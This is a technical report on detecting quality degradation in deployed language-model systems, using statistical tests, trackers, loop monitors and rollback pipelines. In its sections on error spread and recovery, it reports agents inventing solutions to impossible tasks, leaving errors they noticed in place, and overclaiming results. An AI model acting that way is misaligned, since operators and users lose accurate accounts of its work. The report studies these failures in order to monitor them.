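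In the simulation, Pandey generated 100 outputs for each of five weeks. They came from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. Diversity is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it fell 6.7-fold, from 0.20 to 0.03. Pandey held accuracy steady, so the result illustrates that diversity can fall while accuracy doesn't, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

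The simulation also can't support Pandey's claim that the entropy of the outputs falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does. (This entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread over categories, unlike the token entropy discussed earlier.) Accuracy never fell in the simulation, and Pandey reports no production data for the claim. The entropy score didn't fall steadily either. It was higher in the fourth week (0.973) than in the first (0.965), although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared by then.

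The score did not reflect this because it appears to compare the outputs with an even spread over only the categories still in use, so eight evenly used categories get the same score as 20. An operator can avoid this by always dividing by the logarithm of the original number of categories. The fourth week would then score about 0.68 and the last about 0.32.

Falling variety in a language model's replies may be a sign that it has started giving the same stock reply to different questions. Variety would also fall if users began asking more similar questions, so operators need to compare replies to similar mixes of requests.

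The second failure in the table may be a better early sign, because missing data enters the system before the decision that depends on it. In another of Pandey's simulations, the share of incomplete tool responses rose from 4% to 22% while accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. These numbers are also invented, but an operator can count empty fields and old cached values as soon as they arrive.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

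A brittle system may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If a task succeeds with probability $p$, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability

$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model succeeds at a task 95% of the time, two independent runs will have different outcomes 9.5% of the time. This disagreement rises to 32% at a success rate of 80% and to 50% at a success rate of 50%, then falls back to 9.5% at a success rate of 5%. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the model has become consistently wrong.

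The formula treats all wrong answers as identical. If they differ from one another, disagreement between answers keeps rising as the model gets worse. In either case, disagreement results from the success rate, so it can't change before the success rate does. It is still useful because an operator can compare two answers without knowing the correct one.

In the puzzle experiments, for example, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzles at temperature zero but 18.2% with random sampling, so repeated attempts near its limit gave mixed results. Vinay cites research in which outputs on multi-step tasks diverged by more than 20–30% between runs. That figure is too loose for an alarm threshold because normal variation depends on the task and the temperature, so each operator needs a baseline from its own system.

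In a rewording test, the operator writes pairs of requests that should have the same answer and measures how often the answers agree. Pandey's access system needed such a test because the website sent a question in ordinary language, the API sent the same question as separate fields, and each route looked acceptable on its own. The plain agreement rate is easier to interpret than Pandey's proposed score, which multiplies that rate by how similar the paired requests are and so mixes a property of the test questions with the behaviour of the system.

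### Loops, retries and repeated summaries

Some patterns in an agent's record of actions suggest trouble before anyone has judged the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists repeated tool calls without progress as the sign of an endless loop, and truncated history as the sign of a full context window. It also describes a chain of failures in which a tool returns an error, the agent reasons badly while trying to recover, and the attempt turns into a loop. Vinay notes that a looping agent often produces no error, so the first visible symptom may be a timeout.

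The best measurements come from *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer and may take up to 20 steps. Raising the effort setting from low to high improved five of ten models, left four about the same and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini used up its steps on repetitive reasoning and hit the limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. An operator could count these limit hits without reading any reasoning.

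Among the ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.70). Because this compares different models, an operator can't use it to judge whether longer traces from a single model are a warning sign. Frequent changes of approach may be a better one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, wrong answers were more than three times as long as right ones and contained about five times as many switches of approach. Hard questions could cause both the switching and the errors, although Feng and colleagues found a similar link between abandoned steps and errors when they compared attempts at the same question.

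OpenAI's 2025 investigation of Codex found two signs of brittleness in a deployed system. These were retries with longer and longer time limits and repeated summarising of long sessions. Both are easy to count. But users were already complaining when OpenAI investigated, so the investigation doesn't show that either sign would have appeared before the complaints.

### The cognitive companion

Khan and Khan (2026) tried to automate loop detection in *The Cognitive Companion*. They note that common agent frameworks rely on fixed rules. LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, and OpenHands checks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck. Such rules can miss an agent that repeats an idea in new words.

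Khan and Khan built two monitors for the small model Gemma 4 E4B. After every second step, the first prompts the same model to classify the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and adds advice to the agent's prompt if needed. This took about 11% of the running time. The second is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at layer 28 of 42. It needs no extra model calls, and they measured no extra running time.

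The repetition score for two consecutive steps is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Check the log file" and "check the config file" share three of five distinct words, so they score 0.6. In the first test, on the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the first monitor reduced average repetition from 0.37 to 0.18.

The evidence that the probe works is very weak. In the main experiment, only three of the 32 training examples showed degraded reasoning, too few to calculate how well the probe separated them from the rest. The paper's headline score of 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, comes from an earlier set of 35 examples, ten of them degraded. Khan and Khan tried four layers on that set and reported the best result. The labels came from the first monitor, so the probe learned to reproduce another model's labels.

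The main experiment covered six tasks, with three runs of each under each condition, and the model graded its own work. With the probe, quality improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but the liar paradox task improved by 2.04 and the other five by an average of only 0.16. The agent without a monitor did best on three of the six tasks. In some runs, quality seemed to improve even though the monitor never intervened, as one would expect if much of the difference were noise.

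Khan and Khan recommend switching the monitors off for structured tasks, such as designing an algorithm. Their summary gives the probe an average effect of zero on these tasks, but the individual results (0.00 and 0.73) average 0.37. They fairly describe the work as a feasibility study. Even a reliable version of the probe would detect a loop only after it had started, and it would require access to the model's internal states.

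### How one error spreads

Within a session, an agent uses its earlier output as evidence for what to do next. In Pandey's client example, the first step chose the wrong record, the second fetched that client's profile, and the third correctly applied the risk rules to it. Each step passed its own checks, and the case looked more convincing as it went on because every step added details that fitted the original mistake.

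When several agents share a task, one agent may receive another's finished text without any of the doubts behind it. Vinay warns that invented facts can pass between parts of a system with no error signal. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on real business tasks, lists "cascade dependency failure" as one of six common problems. When its purchasing tasks had no possible solution, the agents invented one in most of their answers instead of saying that none existed. An ordering agent that received an invented solution would have no obvious reason to reject it.

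Stored data can carry an error beyond the session in which it occurred. If an agent saves the wrong client number to a database, every later session that reads the record starts with that error, even after engineers have fixed the agent. Pandey's ranking system had a longer feedback loop, because users clicked on what it showed them and their clicks became its next training data. If the database records which model version and session wrote each entry, an operator can later find and check the affected entries.

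### Why small losses matter on long tasks

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

With 20 steps at 99% reliability, this is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. At 97% it is only 54%.

| Steps | 99% per step | 97% per step | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
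| 5 | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 27 points |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 points |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 32 points |

A two-point loss in per-step accuracy is nearly invisible in single-step tests but obvious on tasks of 20 steps or more. If most of a system's traffic is short tasks, its long tasks could therefore reveal a general decline before the average moves much.

The formula also weakens one of Utsho and colleagues' conclusions, because a small, constant error rate can cause a sharp drop in accuracy. The number of Hanoi moves roughly doubles with each disk, so a model that made random errors on 1% of moves would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks and 8% of those with eight. Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop as evidence that models rely on shallow patterns, and expect real reasoning to decline gradually.

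But real models don't have a constant error rate. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50. The rules are the same at both sizes, so a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

### When agents recover from mistakes

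The simple model is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and repair its errors. Lawsen calculates that a model choosing tokens with 99.9% accuracy would almost never write 10,000 tokens without an error, and objects that this kind of argument ignores a model's ability to adapt. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps, the formula becomes

$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54% of 20-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors, and 94% if it repairs 90% of them. If a fault lowers the repair rate from 90% to 50%, success drops to 74%, even though the agent makes no more initial mistakes. Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning, as the Claude Code bug did, could plausibly cause this kind of damage.

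A rise in repairs may also be the earliest of these warning signals. If the repair rate stays at 90% while reliability per step falls from 99% to 97%, task success falls only from 98% to 94%, but the average number of repairs per task triples, from 0.18 to 0.54. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its 2025 tests missed damage partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The prediction depends on the assumed repair rate, and an operator would have to count actual repairs, not just phrases such as "oh wait".

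Shojaee and colleagues found that on moderately hard puzzles, Claude often tried wrong solutions first and reached a correct one later in its reasoning. On puzzles beyond the difficulty threshold, Claude found no correct solutions and often stayed with an early wrong one. An agent's ability to repair its work may therefore disappear on the tasks where it makes the most errors.

Agents may also notice errors and leave them in place. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs in which eight models each attempted 100 research tasks. It recorded a failure labelled "Uncorrected-SelfAware" in 82.5% of the runs, which suggests that the agent recognised a problem and didn't fix it. It also recorded overclaiming in 78.1%. "Uncorrected-SelfAware" is too common to distinguish bad runs from good ones, though a change in its frequency could still be informative.

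Those figures describe failures within single runs and don't give the chance that one agent's error ruins another's work. An operator can measure that chance by planting an error, for example by running a task on a copy of the database 100 times normally and 100 times with a wrong client number inserted after the third step. If 95 of the normal runs succeed and only 38 of the altered ones do, the error has spoiled about 60% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Repeating the test after each update would show whether the agents are getting worse at catching one another's mistakes.

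## How large must a change be before it can be told from noise?

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its pass rate varies from day to day even when nobody has changed anything. An operator should treat a drop as degradation only if chance would rarely produce one that large. A public tracker of Claude Code is a good worked example because its sample size, cost and Anthropic's response are all known.

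### Fifty tasks a day

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers, built a tracker after Anthropic's 2025 report on its serving bugs. Every day the tracker has Claude Code attempt 50 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro and records the share it solves. In late January 2026, Hacker News users discussed the tracker's report that the pass rate had fallen about four points over 30 days, from a baseline of 58% to 54%. MarginLab labelled the fall statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a fall that large less than 5% of the time.

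If the true pass rate is $p$ and the tracker makes $n$ independent runs, 95% of results fall within this margin of $p$:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 runs a day and a score of 58%, the margin of error is 13.7 points, so an unchanged system will score between about 44% and 72% on most days. Over 30 days there are 1,500 runs, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points. A four-point fall therefore can't be told from noise on a single day, but it is statistically significant over a month.

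That conclusion assumes the 58% baseline is exact. One commenter objected that the baseline is also a measurement with its own uncertainty. If MarginLab had measured it over an earlier 1,500 runs, the margin for the difference would be 3.5 points, and the fall would still barely exceed it. With a baseline from one week of runs, the margin would be 5.8 points, which is larger than the fall. Another commenter noticed that the chart began only on January 8, three weeks before the discussion. If testing also began then, there was no earlier month to compare with, and the result depends on how MarginLab arrived at 58%.

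A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, posting as ofirpress, thought much of the movement could be noise and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 runs would reduce the margin for a single day to about two points. On Hacker News, the tracker's author put the cost of 50 runs at $100 to $150 at API prices, so the larger test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. The author agreed that the daily figures were "not super useful" and considered the weekly ones more sensitive.

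Ofirpress also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Several people replied that a tracker ought to measure this, since users suffer from it too. If an overloaded server returns an error, the user can try again later, and the operator should count the run as an outage. If the server silently returns a worse answer, the operator should include the run in the quality score.

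Thariq, from the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. He did not say what the fault did or how far it lowered the pass rate. The fault is unlikely to explain the whole monthly fall. Three days are a tenth of a 30-day period, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 40 points, from 58% to 18%, to lower the monthly average by four points. Another problem may have contributed to the fall, or the baseline may have been too high.

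### How many runs does a four-point fall need?

The margin limits false alarms, but an operator also wants a good chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call power. To detect a fall of size $d$ from a known baseline with 80% power, the number of runs needed is approximately

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a fall of four points from 58%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2436 / 0.0016, or about 1,200 runs, which takes 24 days at 50 runs a day. If the operator must also measure the baseline, both periods contribute noise, and each needs about 2,400 runs.

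| Fall from 58% | Runs, baseline known | Days at 50 a day | Runs in each of two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,800 | 96 | 9,600 |
| 4 points | 1,200 | 24 | 2,400 |
| 8 points | 300 | 6 | 600 |
| 15 points | 85 | 2 | 170 |

Detecting a fall in the pass rate that is half as large takes four times as many runs. These run counts are for tasks with a definite pass or fail, and errors by a judge model would raise them.

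A tracker of this size can easily miss a real but small change. On April 6, 2026, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that MarginLab's tracker read "Nominal". Anthropic had lowered the default effort more than a month earlier and restored it on April 7. If the lower effort reduced scores on these tasks by two points, a 30-day window had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop.

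MarginLab later published the change it requires at each sample size, which *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The margin formula gives 5.2 points for 350 runs and 2.6 for 1,400, so MarginLab's thresholds for those sizes look slightly too low, unless it has allowed for the effect of repeating tasks.

### Repeating the same tasks

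The margin formula assumes that runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. In practice, an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Suppose an agent has 50 tasks and solves 25 of them 95% of the time, 15 of them 5% of the time and 10 of them 45% of the time. Its average success rate is 58%. If the operator runs the same 50 tasks every day, the daily margin is 8.2 points instead of 13.7, because only the results of the 10 uncertain tasks vary much. The operator would therefore need only about a third as many runs as the formula implies to detect a given fall.

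Measurements on real agents show a similar or larger saving. The website all-the-noises splits the random error in benchmark scores into two parts. For one agent that solved 64.2% of its tasks, the total standard error (the typical size of the random error) was 5.4 points. The choice of tasks contributed 5.1 points and variation between reruns contributed 1.7, which add as squares. When both periods use the same tasks, the error from the choice of tasks cancels out. Because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the error, detecting a change in this agent would then take about a tenth as many runs. For a less consistent agent on the same benchmark, with a rerun error of 2.7 points, it would take about a quarter as many.

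An operator can also compare results task by task. Suppose an agent attempts the same 200 tasks once before an update and once after it, passing 116 the first time and 108 the second, a fall of four percentage points. Two separate groups of 200 tasks would often differ that much by chance. But if ten tasks changed from pass to fail and only two from fail to pass, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. If 30 had changed from pass to fail and 22 from fail to pass, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split that uneven about a third of the time. So comparing task by task helps only when the agent is fairly consistent from one run to the next.

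Comparing scores from different sets of tasks can make a small change look large, as a dispute in April 2026 shows. The team behind the BridgeBench benchmark said Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", citing a fall in accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, and a single extra fabrication accounted for much of that drop. BlockPort does not explain why it gives the earlier score on those six tasks as both 87.6% and 83.3%.

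The result from a fixed set applies only to the tasks in it. Running 50 tasks ten times each gives a precise score for those 50, but it can't reveal a fault that affects only other kinds of work. Ofirpress proposes running 300 tasks several times each, which would address both noise and narrow coverage.

### Why daily checking causes false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. An operator who tests each day's results separately for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.95^{30}$). Adding each day's results to a growing total and testing the total helps, but the chance of a false alarm still reaches about 25% after 20 tests and keeps rising with more.

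It is also easy to stop and report on a bad day. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code had fallen to about 52%, from a 65% baseline for Opus 4.7, and Brown calls the fall significant. Brown does not make clear whether 52% is a daily score or a weekly average. The roughly 13-point fall is just inside the 13.2-point margin for one day's score on 50 tasks, but far outside the 5-point margin for a weekly average. In 95 days of testing, about five daily scores would fall outside the daily margin by chance. Brown sells a service for switching between models, but does warn readers against trusting a single bad day.

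### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls over time, so that a run of slightly bad days can raise an alarm when no single day would. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. If $x_t$ is the pass rate on day $t$ and $\mu_0$ is the baseline, the sum is

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\bigr)$$

The allowance $k$ is a shortfall the operator ignores each day, usually half the size of the fall they want to detect. The sum cannot go below zero, so months of good results don't offset a later decline and hide it. The operator raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

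Here is an example with a baseline of 58, an allowance of 2 and a limit of 35, all in percentage points.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 52 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 56 | 46 | 52 | 48 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 28 | 36 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, although every daily score was inside the 14-point margin.

With 50 runs a day, these settings would cause a false alarm about once every six months on average. They would detect a lasting four-point fall after about 16 days and a 15-point fall after about three. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

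The chart is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true pass rate has always been 56% but the operator believes it is 58%, false alarms occur about every 38 days instead of every 180. This is another reason to use more runs for the baseline than for any later period.

### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

Other tests let the operator check the results after every run and stop whenever the evidence seems strong enough, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. They use e-values, which *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines as non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most 1 while the system is unchanged. The operator multiplies the e-values as results arrive and raises an alarm if the product ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. The limit on false alarms holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar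 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars.

To test a 58% baseline against a suspected fall to 54%, the operator can multiply the running product by 0.54/0.58 = 0.931 after each pass and by 0.46/0.42 = 1.095 after each failure. At a true pass rate of 58%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A day with 27 passes and 23 failures raises the product by about 18%, while a day with 29 passes and 21 failures lowers it by 15%. If the pass rate has fallen to 54%, the product reaches 20 after about 920 runs on average, or 18 days at 50 runs a day. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) connects this kind of test to one the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

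The method is slow to detect a fault that starts late. Over 60 healthy days the product would typically shrink to below 0.0001, and after a four-point fall it would then take about 78 days to reach 20. Restarting the product at 1 whenever it drops below 1 avoids this delay, but it turns the method into a form of CUSUM and gives up the guarantee. The operator can then control only how often false alarms occur, because any such monitor will eventually raise one if it runs long enough.

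With any test, operators can also decide in advance how much decline they would tolerate, then test whether the actual decline exceeds that amount. With enough traffic, even a fall of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant, though it may not justify paging an engineer.

### False alarms across many slices

Testing several slices at once creates the same problem as testing on several days. If an operator tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

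$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

or 64%. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each slice has to pass at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% even when the slices overlap. In exchange, each slice needs almost twice as many runs to detect the same fall, about 2,300 instead of 1,200 for four points. Every extra slice therefore makes the others harder to monitor, and a tracker with only 50 runs a day can't usefully divide them 20 ways.

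Automated monitoring can run so many tests that the usual 5% significance level produces thousands of false alarms. The 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues ran roughly 375,000 hourly tests, so at that level they could have expected about 19,000. Instead they required a result at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, plus a minimum absolute size, which left the 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers to confirm earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The share of the 37 that were real is therefore unknown.

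### Testing whether the model has changed

These surveys test whether an API's answers still come from the same probability distribution, which takes far fewer queries than measuring a pass rate. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced the approach in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected ten answers to each of 25 prompts from an API and the same number from a trusted copy of the model, then compared the answers position by position. If answers from the same source match each other more often than they match answers from the other source, the two distributions differ. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they simulated how large it would be if both samples came from the trusted copy.

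With 250 answers from each source, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test also flagged 11 of 31 real API endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Gao and colleagues tested some endpoints on three sets of prompts and used the Bonferroni correction to combine the results.

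The two later methods of Chauvin and colleagues are cheaper and more sensitive. One uses token probabilities (2025), and the other uses prompts whose most likely first tokens are nearly tied (2026). The table reports AUC, the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing). Costs are for hourly queries at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | New queries per test | AUC | Cost per year |
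|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions with known answers | 1,000 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 250 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities (2025) | 10 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Sensitive prompts (2026) | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last result comes from a later round of tests on more models, so it isn't strictly comparable. Model equality testing does worse here than in its own paper because these tests include much smaller changes.

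The sensitive-prompt method sends five prompts three times each and compares the replies with 50 stored replies per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies to a prompt will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so matching replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in 1,000. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days, they also required a change to last at least four days. They found eight such changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

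*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines this approach with e-values. The method converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how far those numbers have shifted, and accumulates the evidence over time, so the operator can stop testing at any point.

### Why a changed distribution need not mean worse output

A provider can alter a model's output distribution by fixing a bug, moving to new hardware or making the model more polite. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems ($R^2$ = 0.39). In one pair of endpoints with a large distance, both had accuracy below 10%, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

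Even an honest provider may run the same model at different precisions or on different hardware. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around the range of legitimate versions. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and it needed a few hundred queries to detect a provider that swapped in another model for 10% of requests.

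Rarer faults take many more queries to detect, because in most tests of this kind the number needed grows with the inverse square of the affected share. Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a test that needs 300 queries to detect a fault affecting 10% of requests would need nearly 50,000 to detect one that rare. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

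Text comparisons can also give too much weight to unimportant differences. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that the final answer to a maths question matters far more than the wording of the derivation, but comparing the whole text mostly measures wording. Two answers that reach the same result but differ in a hundred words look further apart than two that differ only in the last digit of the result.

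An operator can make the test respond to quality by comparing only whether each answer is correct. Gao and colleagues describe this as one version of their method and note that it loses power, because many real changes leave accuracy the same. It also needs as many runs as the pass-rate test, about 2,400 in each period to detect a four-point fall.

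## How would a pipeline combine the measures, and would it have caught the known failures?

OpenAI's engineers assembled parts of a joint monitoring system during their week on Codex in 2025, but they began only after users had complained. Tibo also mentions no measure of how hard the tasks were. To find degradation earlier, an operator has to keep records continuously and include task complexity.

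### From a request to a rollback

When a request arrives, the pipeline opens a record containing the model version, the harness and prompt versions, the effort setting, any experiments switched on for that user and, if the operator can see it, the hardware. Later measurements go into the same record, and a session identifier links the calls an agent makes. Keeping this information together is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging as a barrier, because the parts of an AI system often run in different places and keep separate logs. Without a shared identifier, an operator may know that quality fell on the day somebody changed the prompt, but not whether the bad answers came from sessions with the new prompt.

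Next, before the model answers, the frozen estimator scores the complexity of the opening request.

While the model runs, the software counts reasoning tokens, answer tokens, tool calls and retries. It also records how long each command takes, which turns have no reasoning and how much of the input came from the cache. Recording all this takes almost no compute, so the software can do it for all traffic.

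Quality scores cost more, so the operator scores a sample weighted towards hard tasks. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, with 95% quality, and 20% are hard, with 70% quality. If the operator can afford to score 500 answers a day, a plain random sample would contain about 400 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, while a weighted sample might contain 200 easy and 300 hard.

| Daily sample | Margin on easy tasks | Margin on hard tasks | Margin on fixed-mix quality |
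|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy, 100 hard | ±2.1 points | ±9.0 points | ±2.5 points |
| 200 easy, 300 hard | ±3.0 points | ±5.2 points | ±2.6 points |

The weighted sample measures hard tasks much more precisely, with almost no loss of precision in the overall figure. The operator has to weight each difficulty level's score by its share of the fixed mix, because a plain average of the 500 scores would give 80% instead of the true 90%. The operator also has to calculate median effort separately for each level.

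The probe set helps locate the cause of a drop. If live quality and probe scores fall together, the system itself has probably got worse. If only live quality falls, the cause may be new kinds of requests, or a part of the system that the probes don't reach. If only probe scores fall, the fault may affect few real users, or the judge model may fail to detect it in live traffic.

The pipeline raises an alarm when one of these measures crosses its limit. A participant in a NIST workshop told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. It helps to decide in advance who receives each alarm and what that person checks first.

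To find the cause, engineers replay stored tasks while changing one component at a time. If 70% of the tasks pass with the old harness and old model, 60% with the new harness and old model, and 70% with the old harness and new model, the new harness is the likely cause. If quality falls only when both are new, the two don't work well together, as happened when skills written for earlier models caused trouble with GPT-6 Astra. Agents should run these replays on copies of files and databases.

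Rerunning failed cases with only the old prompt can wrongly suggest that a prompt change caused the failures. If an agent succeeds at each task 70% of the time, and engineers rerun 100 failures with last month's prompt, about 70 will succeed even if the prompt makes no difference. Engineers have to rerun the same cases with the current prompt too and compare the results.

The last step is to roll back the change or reroute the work. Operators can restore an old prompt, send hard tasks to another model or, as OpenAI did, take weak hardware out of service. If quality doesn't recover, what they changed wasn't the cause. They also need to check each platform separately, because a fix can reach some later than others. Anthropic's September 2025 routing fix reached its own services and its partners' clouds on different dates.

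An operator can also catch a bad change before everyone receives it. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. If a random 10% of sessions get the new version, the operator can compare them with the other 90% over the same days. Both groups then have the same mix of tasks, which may not be true of sessions from two different weeks.

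### Reading the changes together

The table applies to one complexity level at a time, except for its first row, which concerns the mix of levels.

| What changed | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder traffic, stable quality at each level | New users, a busy season or a change in the complexity estimator | Rescore last month's requests. If the scores match the old ones, leave the system alone |
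| Less effort, lower quality | A lower effort setting, an instruction to be brief, lost context or a model that stops too early | Replay hard tasks with the old settings and prompt |
| Less effort, stable quality | A more efficient model or harness, or a judge that misses the loss | Have experts mark some of the hardest tasks, then set a new effort baseline |
| More effort, stable quality | More mistakes that the agent repairs, failing tools, a higher effort setting or tasks that are harder in a way the estimator misses | Count repairs, retries and tool errors per task |
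| Stable effort, lower quality | A serving fault, outdated documents or a change in the judge | Have the judge rescore answers that experts have marked, then compare quality by hardware |

Four of the five rows include a possible error in the estimator or the judge. These errors are quick to rule out, so it makes sense to check for them before looking for a fault in the system.

When effort rises but quality stays stable, an increase in repairs can be an early warning. This pattern is the easiest to dismiss because users are still getting good answers. If effort rises and quality falls, the agent may be stuck in loops, or the tasks may have become harder in a way the estimator did not detect.

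One change can also fall into two rows. For example, a lower effort setting may leave quality stable on easy tasks but reduce it on hard ones.

### Pooling tasks that rely on the same ability

Splitting traffic into levels and slices leaves few scored answers in each, especially when an organisation uses one model for dozens of small jobs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals get round this with capability-based monitoring, in which they group tasks by the ability they rely on and monitor each group as a whole. The paper lists eight such abilities, including summarising, translating, extracting information and classifying.

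An older medical model, such as one that predicts sepsis, learns one task from one population of patients. Hospitals therefore expect it to get worse as their patients change, and they monitor it on its own. Kellogg and colleagues see no reason to assume the same inevitable decline in a general language model, because it wasn't trained on one hospital's discharge summaries. But they expect a weakness in summarising to appear wherever the hospital uses the model to summarise.

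In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations with patients and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in all three, but too rarely to reveal a trend in any one task. When the hospital pools the findings from all three, it sees that the model leaves things out once the input exceeds a certain length. A program that shortens the input then fixes the problem in all three tasks.

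A hypothetical example shows why pooling helps. Suppose reviewers check 150 outputs from each of three tasks every month and normally find three per task with missing information. One month they find six in each task. In a single task, chance would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so the result would not trigger an alert. Across all three tasks, the total is 18 instead of the usual nine, and chance would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

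Pooling can also hide a fault. If one task rises from three cases to eight while the other two stay at three, the pooled total is 14. A total at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the pooled alarm does not go off. The faulty task would stand out if it were monitored alone, because eight or more cases would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

| | Each task alone | Tasks pooled by ability |
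|---|---|---|
| Small fault shared by several tasks | Easy to miss | Easier to detect |
| Fault in one task's prompt or data | Easier to detect | Easy to miss |
| Number of charts | Grows with every new use | Stays close to the number of abilities |
| Choice of quality measure | Can fit the task closely | Has to suit all the tasks |

An operator can use both pooled alarms, to catch faults in the model, and a separate check on each important task. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician reviews, still need their own monitoring. Pooling also works well when inputs are grouped by complexity. The imaginary hospital's fault affected long inputs, so it would have been clearest in long inputs pooled from all three tasks.

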